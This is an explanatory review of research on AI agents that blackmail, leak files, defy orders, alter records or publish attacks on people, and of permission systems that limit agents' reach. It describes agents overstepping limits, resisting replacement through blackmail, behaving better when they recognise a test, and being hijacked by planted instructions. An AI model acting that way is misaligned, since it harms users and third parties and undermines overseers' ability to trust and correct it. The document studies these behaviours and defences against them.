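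These rates come from a situation that Anthropic designed to produce blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any potential successor agreed with him. Anthropic also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. It put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged models to use all of them. The 96% rate therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would blackmail anyone.

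### How training changed the results

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but it gave the models little guidance for situations in which they could act.

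They think Claude behaved this way because it read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems often do in the science fiction it had learned from. One test supports this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Training on examples of good conduct reduced misbehaviour only modestly in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which an assistant could have reached its goal by unethical means but didn't, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. These figures are averages across three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so they aren't comparable with the 96% for blackmail alone.

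They then produced new answers to the same kind of scenario, and in these the assistant more often discussed the ethics of its actions. The rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so the improvement seems to have come from the reasons it gave.

In a third set of examples, a user described their own ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the AI itself faced no temptation. This set worked as well as the best of the earlier ones with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The result is also more encouraging because the examples looked so little like the test. A model that improves after being trained on near-copies of a test may have learned only to handle that test.

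Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, none of which had that training. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model that had that training.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It did so in the system cards of later models, which are the safety reports that a developer publishes with new models.

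Progress has been less steady on broader measures. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is the company's most robust yet on one outside benchmark of planted instructions, but a slight step back on overall misaligned behaviour. In OpenAI's tests in realistic browsing and office settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or take excessive access. That result matters to anyone who connects an agent to a bank account, but it concerns careless or destructive actions, not threats.

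### Models that recognize a test

A low blackmail rate is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it detected a test. Anthropic examined this in the 2025 study by telling Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use.

| What Opus 4 concluded | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| This is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
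| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not given |

The model was more than eight times as likely to blackmail Kyle when it concluded that the situation was real. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the blackmail, because Anthropic didn't control which conclusion the model reached. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determines its behaviour. Still, the result counts against the idea that models blackmail people only because they know the story is fiction.

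The original scenarios soon became hard to use because models recognized them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognized them in many runs where it didn't mention this. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

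A later experiment changed the model's internal activity instead of relying on its written reasoning. Researchers can sometimes find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a particular idea, and weaken them. Lynch and colleagues report that weakening the patterns linked to recognizing a test in Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate on the original scenario from 0% to about 7%.

So the score of zero depended partly on the model recognizing the test. But 7% is far below the 79% that the model's predecessor, Sonnet 4, reached under the harshest conditions in 2025, so training had probably changed more than the model's ability to recognize a test. Both conclusions are uncertain, because the suppression may have been incomplete, in which case the true figure could be higher, or it may have disturbed something else in the model.

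The newest models recognize tests more often. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The blogger cheema, who collected these numbers, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the system card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down, or by how much.

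*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment suggesting that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. The experiment used a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Cheating on a programming task is also very different from blackmail. Still, if a model behaves better when told it is being tested, it could look safer in a laboratory than it is when it has access to someone's email.

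#### Who grades the tests?

AI models often grade these tests too, because people can't read thousands of transcripts, and the graders can be biased. Lynch and colleagues gave several models transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on moral grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, to which the correct answer was no.

Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86% of the time when told that the right answer would help train such refusals out of future models. Its error rate was 17% when the consequences were reversed. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the 86% to 7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. GPT-5.5's error rate was 11% under the original wording, but the transcripts all involved causes that Claude models tend to favour.

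There is no sign that this bias affected the blackmail results, and a threat to expose an affair is fairly easy to identify. The bias matters more in tests where a model breaks its instructions for an apparently good reason.

### An agent that acted against its user

Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation of this kind, in which GPT-5.5 controlled the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder closing his company. Marcus asked it to notify investors of their final payments, based on a total of $180,000. His files showed a $35,000 payment to himself and included a note in which the company's lawyer told him not to send any notice until she had approved the figure.

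In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and then found stronger evidence that the figure was misleading. It passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer through Slack. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but later, while he was away, it wrote to tell investors not to rely on the notice.

GPT-5.5 acted against its user without permission, and in the second case against a direct order, but this wasn't blackmail. In the published account, it never offered to withhold the disclosure if Marcus corrected the figure or did anything else.

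The case would have been harder to classify if GPT-5.5 had first made a conditional threat, telling Marcus that it would alert the investors unless he corrected the notice. The investors had a strong claim to accurate figures, and the demand would have been obviously connected to the threatened report, unlike the demand to join a clinical trial in Kiener's example. On Wertheimer's moral baseline, the threat might not have been coercion. The threats to Kyle can't be defended this way, because his affair had nothing to do with which software his company used.

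Although many people would sympathize with an agent that warned investors about a fraud, Lynch and colleagues argue that it should only have refused to help any further, because nobody can take back a warning and the model might be wrong about its user. The agent could then accuse an innocent person, using private files taken out of context as evidence. The conduct rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models also favour refusal over this kind of action.

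Lynch and colleagues don't say how often models leaked from the laptop. They did measure the opposite failure, in which a model created or altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against Marcus. GPT-5.5 did this in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

#### Pressure without a threat

In another simulation, models worked at an AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety claim. A model sent confidential information outside the company without permission in nine of the 260 runs (about 3.5%), which covered 13 models.

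In one run of an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a frightened junior employee who had been asking it about the matter. It gave her evidence, told her that the files might soon disappear and thanked her for not walking away. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. She eventually asked for help wording a question and posted it to researchers at other companies.

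The agent would not have penalized Jenny if she had refused, so this was persuasion rather than coercion. It was still pressure on someone who had said several times that she was afraid. An agent that knows its user well could apply the same kind of pressure without making a threat.

Users can also use an agent against someone else. In one simulated run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. In another, it searched an ex-wife's synced files to build a dossier for a settlement. The second case closely resembles how former partners misuse shared accounts, except that the agent does the searching.

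### The MJ Rathbun incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The task was labelled "Good first issue", which marks it as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every submission, so Shambaugh rejected the change.

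According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. It published a 1,100-word attack that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact, and it posted a link to the attack under the rejected submission. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologized but continued to submit code to other projects.

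Shambaugh thinks the attack was meant to shame him into accepting the code, and Lynch and colleagues write that the agent meant to coerce him into reversing his decision. It's doubtful that the attack meets Nozick's conditions for coercion, because the agent published it straight away and, in Shambaugh's account, didn't offer to withdraw the post if he changed his mind. Some of the scholars Kiener mentions count pressure through shame as coercion, so they might still call the attack coercive.

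An attack on one person can also intimidate others. A maintainer who has read about Shambaugh might accept a poor submission to avoid similar treatment. Shambaugh didn't give in, but he was unusually well prepared. He recognized the author as an AI agent, had already removed his personal information from data brokers' lists, and had time to draft a public reply the same day.

He wasn't the agent's user and hadn't connected any accounts to it. The agent needed only public information and somewhere to publish, so limits on its access to private accounts would have done little to protect him. A rule that a person must approve each post could have stopped the attack.

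#### How much did a person direct the agent?

At first nobody knew who ran MJ Rathbun, and some readers suspected a person of writing the posts with a chatbot's help. In a later post, Shambaugh used the account's public activity to work out when it had been active. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. No person works like that, so software was clearly running the account, though the pattern doesn't rule out that someone sent it an instruction along the way.

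The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He said he gave the agent little guidance, hadn't asked for the attack and hadn't read it before publication. When the agent told him about the negative reaction, he reportedly replied, "You should act more professional." He left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

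He also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The instructions also invited the agent to edit the file as it learned about itself, so some of the wording may be the agent's own.

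The operator had an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack, and nobody can fully check an anonymous account. But Shambaugh, who had more reason than most to doubt him, believes the agent probably wrote the post on its own. Most likely, no one ordered the attack, but the operator gave the agent a combative character, let it publish without review and was slow to stop it. A company that sells agents to the public probably wouldn't choose those settings, but anyone who installs OpenClaw can.

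### Do contrived tests predict real conduct?

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic wrote the secret, the deadline and the motive that led to the blackmail, and blocked the honest alternatives. In real life, Alex could have appealed to the chief executive, or Kyle could have listened. No model blackmailed anyone without the added pressures.

In the most extreme scenario in the 2025 study, Kyle was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and Alex could cancel the call to the emergency services. Most of the models in the published results canceled it at least half the time. Anthropic itself called this scenario extremely contrived.

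The models' reasoning also supports the sceptics. Opus 4 concluded in nearly two-thirds of runs that it was being tested. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that it treated the prompt as the start of a story, its threats may just continue the plot and be little evidence of how it would act when doing ordinary work such as managing a calendar. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog went further and called such experiments "advertisements disguised as research", saying they make the models look more capable than they are.

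Defenders of the tests can reply that a crash test is also contrived, because it is meant to find out what breaks, not to represent ordinary driving. Anthropic tuned its prompts on two Claude models, yet most of the other models also blackmailed Kyle, so the behaviour wasn't specific to one model. Opus 4 also behaved worse when it took the situation to be real. If a model sends a blackmail message from a real mailbox, it makes little difference to the victim whether the model was continuing a thriller.

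Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute set for Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its instructions and took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. It didn't threaten a user, but its actions are a reason to doubt that misbehaviour in tests affects only fictional companies.

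The defenders' best example is the AI agent MJ Rathbun. When a man blocked its goal, the agent looked for damaging information about him and used it. Events followed much the same order as in the Summit Bridge tests, though no researcher had arranged them. The cases differ in that MJ Rathbun made no private threat and its operator had told it not to back down.

Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. The chance that an agent blackmails its user is the chance that it ends up in a situation like Alex's, multiplied by the chance that it then makes a threat. The tests estimate the second number for one kind of situation, but provide almost no information about the first.

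Suppose 10 million people use personal agents, and each year one user in 100,000 has an agent that faces removal, knows a damaging secret and has a strong goal. Of those 100 cases a year, about seven would lead to attempted blackmail at Sonnet 4.5's 7% rate with test recognition suppressed, and 96 would at Opus 4's 96% rate. If only one user in 10 million were in that position, there would be at most about one attempt a year with either model. These user figures are invented, but the real ones could vary as widely, so even a very accurate blackmail rate wouldn't be enough to determine how worried users should be.

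Reports from real use would be more useful evidence. When Anthropic published its study in 2025, it knew of no real case of any company's model behaving this way. Muse and the other mass-market personal agents came later, so the statement doesn't cover them. Someone whose agent had threatened to reveal a secret would also have a good reason not to report the threat.

The simulated agents had less varied access than many personal agents now have. Alex had a company's mail, and GPT-5.5 had the files on a laptop and a way to send messages. Neither scenario gave the model a person's phone, payments and car together, and the threats against Kyle all relied on private information. The results therefore can't show whether a model would threaten to lock someone out or leave a bill unpaid, or whether holding several accounts would make threats more likely.

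## How far can least privilege reduce an agent's reach?

Least privilege would limit an agent's access to what each task needs, leaving it less to misuse. Training may make a model less inclined to threaten anyone, but limits on access still help if the training fails or someone hijacks the agent. Agents don't reliably limit themselves, because many will use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

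### How often do agents choose too much power?

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 language models 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, education and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary powers, and the other three went further, for example by using administrator access or exposing more data. Two AI models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases, so a model that used a stronger tool didn't need it.

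Each ordinary tool returned a temporary error the first time a model called it and worked the second time. In one task, a user asked the model to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool reported that its server was briefly unavailable. The model could have tried again or used either of two other ordinary tools, but it switched to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks.

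Six of the 11 models used a stronger tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that agents often choose over-privileged tools. The figure is correct, but it includes tasks in which models switched to a stronger tool only after simulated failures. GPT-5.2, for example, went straight to a stronger tool in 5 tasks, but switched after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

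How often agents used excess power also varied greatly by model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 3%. None of the 11 models is among today's strongest, which may do so even less often.

General safety training didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both became much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, but one model's rate of excess power fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Apparently, a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to use modest tools for harmless ones.

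Telling models to prefer the weakest sufficient tool, and to retry before using a stronger one, made them choose unnecessarily powerful tools less often. The instruction had less effect once tools began to fail, which is when models were most likely to choose stronger ones. Training against this habit worked better. It cut the share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B used an unnecessarily powerful tool from 64.9% to 27.0%, and barely changed its scores on general knowledge and mathematics. A model that still does this in more than a quarter of tasks needs limits that it can't override.

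### Working out the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between the agent and the user's accounts and enforces such limits. The program keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent a session token that works only through MiniScope. The agent starts with no permissions.

MiniScope first builds a hierarchy from each service's published list of OAuth scopes and the operations they permit. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, MiniScope places the broader scope higher. Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, for example, the scope for reading public events permits more operations than the scope for reading events in general.

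Scopes also overlap, so MiniScope can't simply take the narrowest scope for each operation and add them up. Of Google Calendar's 37 operations, 24 are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore solves a small optimization problem:

minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*<sub>*v*</sub>, so that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call

Here *x*<sub>*v*</sub> is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of operations that the scope permits. Suppose a plan makes two calls. Scope A permits 5 operations, including the first call, scope B permits 4, including the second, and scope C permits 12, including both. MiniScope chooses A and B because cost(A) + cost(B) is 9, while cost(C) is 12.

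Counting operations is a crude way to measure danger, because one operation that permanently deletes mail may be more dangerous than ten that read it. Developers can use a different measure.

Zhu and colleagues follow a single Gmail request through the system:

1. The user asks the agent to reply to the latest email about next week's event and say they are free on Friday.
2. The agent plans to list the messages and open the relevant one.
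3. MiniScope calculates that read-only access is enough and asks the user for it. The user can allow it once, for this session or always, or refuse.
4. The user agrees. MiniScope checks each call, attaches the real credential and passes the call to Gmail.
5. The email is about a film night, but it also tells the reader to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan.
6. MiniScope calculates that sending and deleting together require full access to the mailbox, and asks the user again.
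7. The user refuses, and the task stops.

The email isn't deleted, but the user doesn't get their reply, because the second request combined something they wanted with something they didn't. The protection also depends on the user noticing the word "delete". If the planted text had changed the reply's recipient instead, MiniScope would have asked only for permission to send mail, which would look reasonable. Zhu and colleagues say their system doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted.

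MiniScope has no separate accuracy score because the tests used its own answers as the standard. It calculates the least permissive set of scopes for a plan, but the agent writes the plan and may have included the wrong steps. Leading commercial language models chose the same permissions as MiniScope 70–83% of the time, while open models did so only 20–34% of the time.

The checks made tasks take 1–6% longer, not counting the time users spend deciding. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user. Real users might behave differently, since a language model wrote the requests and played one of the users.

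The same calculation can show whether a commercial connector asks for too much access. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues checked ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors and found six with excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations, but the tools it offered at the time needed only 32. It could have changed or deleted mail, although its interface advertised read-only features.

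### Checking the details of each action

MiniScope limits which operations an agent can use, but not the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. Other methods check those details too.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes task-scoped authorization, in which the user's request itself serves as the permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Citi a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. The paper's system, PAuth, also sends the request to the banks. Chase uses a language model to translate it into the one payment it should expect, a quarter of the Citi balance, paid to Citi. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but it would ask the user before accepting $101, or $100 to anyone else.

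In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls, which changed amounts, swapped tools or skipped conditions the user had set. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls, and the user didn't have to approve each call.

The drawback is that every service has to adopt the system and run a language model. Each service also receives the user's request, which could reveal private information. For example, if someone asked an agent to pay off their credit card with a refund from a clinic, the card company would learn about the clinic.

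*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the check between the agent and its tools, so the outside services don't have to change. Its rules cover both the tool and the details of the call. For example, a user asks an agent to do what a particular email says. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that would allow this.

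A separate logic program then checks whether each proposed change would allow the agent to do more than before. Progent immediately applies changes that only narrow the rules, but expansions need approval. If a planted instruction later causes the language model to propose permission to forward the inbox, the logic program will still classify this as an expansion, and the user can refuse. In one test, only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

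*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that uses mandatory access control, meaning fixed rules that the agent can't change. SEAgent labels each tool by how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy, and records how information moves through the agent. One rule blocks sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside text. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

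Parkinson and colleagues propose intervening earlier, while the agent is still choosing what to do. Their system would give the agent a budget and each permission a price, with higher prices for more powerful permissions. The agent sees the price of each option before it chooses, and can save budget by handing back permissions it has finished with. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws all permissions above a small baseline.

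Several of these teams used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, workplace and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads.

| Method | Where it acts | Result | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Between the agent's plan and the user's accounts | Cheapest set of scopes for each plan | A user who notices excessive requests |
| PAuth | At each outside service | 634 of 634 improper calls blocked, in a test built on AgentDojo | Clear requests and honest services |
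| Progent | At each tool call | Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Good decisions about expansions |
| SEAgent | Along the path from information to action | Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.1% to 0% | Correct labels on every tool |
| Parkinson and colleagues' proposal | During planning, and when the system issues credentials | No experiments yet | A single system that controls all the agent's access |

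Each team used its own set-up, so the gap between 1% and 0% may mean little. But software outside the model stopped nearly all of the attacks in these tests, including many that had fooled the unprotected agents.

Strict checks can also stop useful work. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a system that blocks improper calls and removes protected information before the agent sees it. Their employer, Redpanda Data, has a fuller version in production. Across 3,621 trials with simulated business records, the share in which a protected value was exposed or a forbidden action was completed fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. But the share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

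Some of the lost work was work the agents shouldn't have done. When Millstone and colleagues counted only results that were both useful and safe, the rate rose by about 22 percentage points. A user of a personal agent might still be annoyed, since they see the unfinished task but not the leak the system prevented.

### Which permissions are dangerous together?

Some permissions are much riskier together than separately. One example is Simon Willison's lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out.

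Meta's Agents Rule of Two is similar but stricter. According to Parkinson and colleagues, an agent following it should have at most two of these in the same session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change things. The table applies both rules to some possible agents.

| What the agent can do | Has the lethal trifecta? | Meets the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
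| Read mail and summarize it for the user | No | Yes |
| Read web pages and post comments, without access to private data | No | Yes |
| Send invitations to people in the address book, without reading replies | No | Yes |
| Read and delete mail, but not send anything | No | No |
| Read and send mail | Yes | No |

The difference matters for leverage because the Rule of Two, unlike the trifecta, covers destructive actions as well as leaks. The agent that can read and delete mail can't leak a secret, but a stranger's email could make it destroy the user's records.

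Both rules would prevent a personal agent from doing much of what people want, since answering email requires reading strangers' messages and sending private replies. A person would have to approve each reply.

A rule that checks only current permissions would also be easy to evade. An agent could read private files, give up access to them and then ask for permission to post online. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose recording every risky property a session has involved. The agent could start afresh only in a new session, with its memory of the old one erased.

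Their prices depend on the same record. If the session has involved a fraction φ of a forbidden combination, the system multiplies prices by 1/(1 − φ). Under the Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 once the session has one of the three properties and 3 once it has two. The system refuses to allow the third, whatever the agent's budget.

Suppose reading has a weight of 1 and writing has a weight of 3. An agent that has seen untrusted text uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute to read a public code project. Reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing adds power, which raises the weight to 4, and a second risky property, which raises the multiplier to 3. In an illustrative simulation, an agent that asked for write permission only when it was ready to make a repair used 93 units. Holding both permissions from the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

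Nobody has yet tested whether a real agent would respond to such prices. In a second simulation, a hijacked agent couldn't publish any private code, but it had access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out. Reading a secret takes seconds, so a rule that stops the agent from sending private data out matters more here than charging it for continued access.

### Would a separate agent for each account help?

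A user could avoid dangerous combinations by giving one agent access to their mail, another to their bank account and a third to their car. As the earlier five-account example showed, a hijacker who controls only one account has much less to threaten the user with.

The closest tested system is IsolateGPT, which assigns a separate language model to each tool and uses a central one to plan the work. Ji and colleagues compared it with an unprotected agent on everyday tasks.

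| Tools the task needed | Correct calls, ordinary agent | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Time, ordinary agent | Time, IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 10.8 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 10.4 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 15.5 seconds | 64.4 seconds |

IsolateGPT stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but it was much worse at tasks that needed several tools and wrongly treated 18% of the harmless two-tool tasks as attacks. These results come from Ji and colleagues, who built a competing system, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, any strict separation is likely to make an agent somewhat less useful, because an agent that can't see the calendar can't notice that a flight clashes with a meeting.

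Letting the agents talk to each other restores some of the usefulness and some of the danger. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the danger with one agent that controlled a smart lock and a search agent that had no access to it. Hidden instructions made the search agent ask the other agents to unlock the front door, and the lock agent did so. The attack also worked when the search agent was not itself malicious but had read an instruction planted online.

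This is the confused deputy problem again, with one agent using its authority on behalf of another. Separate credentials don't prevent it, because the lock agent used its own credential as intended. SEAgent blocked the attack by tracing the request back to an agent that the researchers had labelled untrusted. However, Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks of this kind and relied on individual cases.

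The central planner can be a weak point too. When attackers planted instructions in a database that IsolateGPT's planner consulted, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. Dividing accounts among several agents therefore does little to protect a user if another agent can control them all.

Separation works best when the agents can't contact each other and the user passes information between them. That is reasonable for a car and a bank account, which rarely need to work together, but it would be tiresome for mail and a calendar.

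### Where narrow permissions break down

#### Vague requests

Someone who asks an agent to "deal with anything urgent while I'm away" hasn't said which accounts the agent will need, so even the smallest set of permissions that is enough for the request could cover nearly all of them.

Even a more specific request may leave out details that the agent has to find in an email or on a web page. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that software can't safely use this text to set permissions, because an attacker may have written some of it. Clearing the agent's memory before each new decision would be safer, but the agent would lose its progress.

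Many tests avoid this difficulty. Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous, and suggest that an agent could read its interpretation back to the user first. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests task-specific credentials, but the researchers supplied the list of permitted actions for each task. These results show that software can enforce a narrow permission once somebody has defined it, but they don't show how to define one from an ordinary person's request.

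#### Too many prompts

Asking the user is the usual solution to vagueness, but people tire of being asked. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of the requests may have been sensible. The experiment described earlier is better evidence of carelessness, because most testers failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command.

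At MiniScope's simulated rates, a person who made 500 requests would have to answer between 90 and 300 prompts for Gmail alone. They could choose "always allow" and see only a few, but the agent would then keep its permissions between tasks, which least privilege is supposed to prevent.

Progent's 6% is more encouraging, although it is a share of rule changes, not of requests. Grouping prompts might also help. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, a hijacked agent's requests for 22 private projects reached the owner as a single question. If the agent's task is to summarize public comments, a person is much more likely to notice a request for 22 private projects than one odd request among 22. Parkinson and colleagues also recommend that the system write the explanation from its own records, because a hijacked agent would write a misleading one.

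#### Agents that use a screen

An agent that works through a browser or a phone screen clicks at positions on the screen instead of calling a named tool such as "send email". The same click could open a photograph or confirm a payment, which is why Christodorescu and colleagues describe rules about clicks and keystrokes as brittle.

A system called ceLLMate instead checks the messages a browser sends to a website, which show more clearly what the agent is trying to do, whichever button it pressed. But the system needs information from each website's developers, and somebody still has to turn the user's request into suitable rules. MiniScope doesn't cover agents that log in to websites as the user would, and Zhu and colleagues leave them to future work. A user with such an agent therefore lacks most of the protection described here.

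#### Tasks that need several accounts

Some tasks require broad access. An agent preparing a tax return may need bank records, receipts from the mailbox and files from an employer. Even if it had only the access needed for that job, the agent would still see a large part of someone's life.

Narrow permissions can at least expire when the work ends. If an agent loses its access after a two-hour job, someone who hijacks it the following week can use only any records it has kept.

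Sometimes an agent needs information from a source that an attacker can influence. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The agent ran under CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads any outside text. An attacker's message supplied a different ID, so the agent followed the correct steps but gave the wrong person access. A rule against using messages to control the door would have blocked both the attack and the homeowner's request. It is probably better to show the homeowner the name attached to the ID and ask them to confirm it.

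### Does any method measure total reach?

Most of these systems examine one call or one task at a time. When a plan involves several services, MiniScope solves each service's part separately. It would request the smallest mail permission and the smallest bank permission without checking what an agent could do with both.

PAuth covers more, because it can follow a value from one service to another and check a payment against the whole request. But it checks each request separately. An agent could learn a little about the user's health on Monday and their debts on Tuesday through two legitimate tasks. SEAgent similarly clears its record of the path after each round, restoring only the parts that a later request needs.

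In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) hide risky tools until the task requires them and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use them. They acknowledge that their labels rate each tool separately and so miss the danger of combining individually harmless tools. Millstone and colleagues include rules about cumulative use in their design but didn't test them.

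Surapani and colleagues reached a similar result in their review of ten families of security methods. They rated each family on whether it could keep an agent from combining information beyond what the original task required. Eight did not help, and the other two helped only partially. The ratings cover only the work they reviewed, so other methods may do better.

Parkinson and colleagues' proposal comes closest to measuring total reach, because it adds up everything an agent holds above its baseline and gives extra weight to combinations. It would be difficult to apply to a personal agent, because all the agent's access would have to pass through one system. The company behind the agent is best placed to run that system, but it would then be policing itself.

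The prices would also need to reflect more than the power to change things. In the proposal's example, reading has the lowest weight, although private data does raise the price through the forbidden combinations. Reading a mailbox should have a higher price because it can help to open other accounts. None of these methods includes the account access graphs described earlier, which would show that link. A useful measure of total reach would have to use both, listing what an agent can do directly in its accounts and then adding whatever those accounts can open.

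### What if the agent itself turns against its user?

Most of these tests measure whether an outsider can hijack an agent. Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent won't exceed its authority unless an attacker prompts it. Yang and colleagues tested how models behave without an attacker, but they measured a preference for convenient tools, not hostility.

Some of the protection should still apply when an agent acts on its own aims, because software can block a forbidden payment whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. Sharma and colleagues and Millstone and colleagues both treat the agent as untrusted, whether an attack or a fault in the model makes it misbehave. An agent that decided for itself to send a user's savings to a stranger should meet the same barrier as a hijacked one. The evidence is indirect, because none of these tests used a model that was pursuing its own aim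 and looking for ways around the limits.

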